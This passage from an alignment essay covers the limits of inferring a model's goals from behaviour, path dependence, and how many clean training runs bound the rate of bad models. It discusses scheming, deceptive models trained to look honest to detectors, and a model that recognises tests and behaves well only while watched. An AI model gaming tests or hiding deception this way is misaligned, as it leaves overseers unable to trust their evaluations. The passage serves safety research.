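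If 90% of the training patients had been at the new level, each range would be only 10 points wide. Ranges of 30% to 40% for A and 60% to 70% for B would then guarantee that the AI chooses B. Bellot and colleagues prove that, if a change fixes some variable at a known value, an observer can rule out an action exactly when its range lies entirely below another action's range. If the observer knows that something will change but not how, no amount of training data can rule out any action.

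An observer can infer less about an AI's preferences if the AI pursues a substitute for the intended goal. If the substitute counts a result as good in at least 90% of the cases where the intended goal does, the observer can still put some limits on those preferences, though wider ones. Without any known relationship between the two goals, the observer can't set any limits.

These are limits on what behaviour alone can show. They don't apply to an observer who can examine the model's internal activity or who knows something about its inductive bias.

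### Grounds for optimism

Inductive bias might be regular enough to learn by experiment. Brown and Young could predict most of their maze agents' choices from training history, and Marty and colleagues could predict when networks would switch features. Belrose and Pope also cite Miller and colleagues, who found that accuracy in training predicts accuracy on test data very well, even when the test data look fairly different.

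Hubinger notes that if path dependence is low, one can predict the result of a training process from the results of similar ones. A developer could then vary the data in many small runs, measure how the models behave in unfamiliar situations, and use the results to choose the data for the large run.

If path dependence is high, meaning that early events in training determine the result, developers could examine the model early and correct a bad substitute goal before the model understands the training process. Hubinger argues that the model isn't trying to hide anything at that stage. He warns against waiting until a model is deceptive and then training it to appear honest on whatever tool detected the deception.

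Small experiments can still mislead. Marty and colleagues' networks switched from relying on a dependable feature to relying on a less dependable one as their data grew, so a developer who tested only smaller data sets would have predicted the wrong behaviour. Scheming is harder to study this way, because a small model may not understand its situation well enough to scheme. In that case, even a hundred harmless small models would be little evidence that a large one is safe.

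### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose that a developer repeats a training procedure n times and finds no bad model. If the procedure produces a bad model with probability p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 20 runs, this is close to 3/n.

| Runs, none of them bad | Highest compatible rate |
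|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The true rate of bad models may be much lower than the figure in the table, but 25 clean runs are too few to show that bad models are rare. Few developers could afford to train a large model even 25 times.

The calculation assumes that the runs resemble the run that produces the deployed model. Twenty-five fine-tunings of one pretrained model all share the same pretraining seed, so they provide little evidence about what would happen with a different one. In Yang and Park's experiment, the pretraining seed mattered more than the fine-tuning seed.

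If path dependence is very low, nearly all runs turn out alike, so p is close to 0 or 1 and one thoroughly tested run is very informative. If path dependence is high, p could be anywhere in between, and developers need many runs to estimate it.

A developer who has trained a model can also test it directly, using the same formula with test inputs in place of runs. If the model handles a million requests without misconduct, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that its rate of misconduct is below about three in a million on requests from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to other requests.

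The table also assumes that a bad model always fails the test. If it fails only with probability s, the highest compatible rate becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

With 25 clean runs and a test that catches half of all bad models, the upper limit on p is about 23%. For a model that recognises every test and behaves well until the test ends, s is zero, and no number of clean runs would put an upper limit on p.
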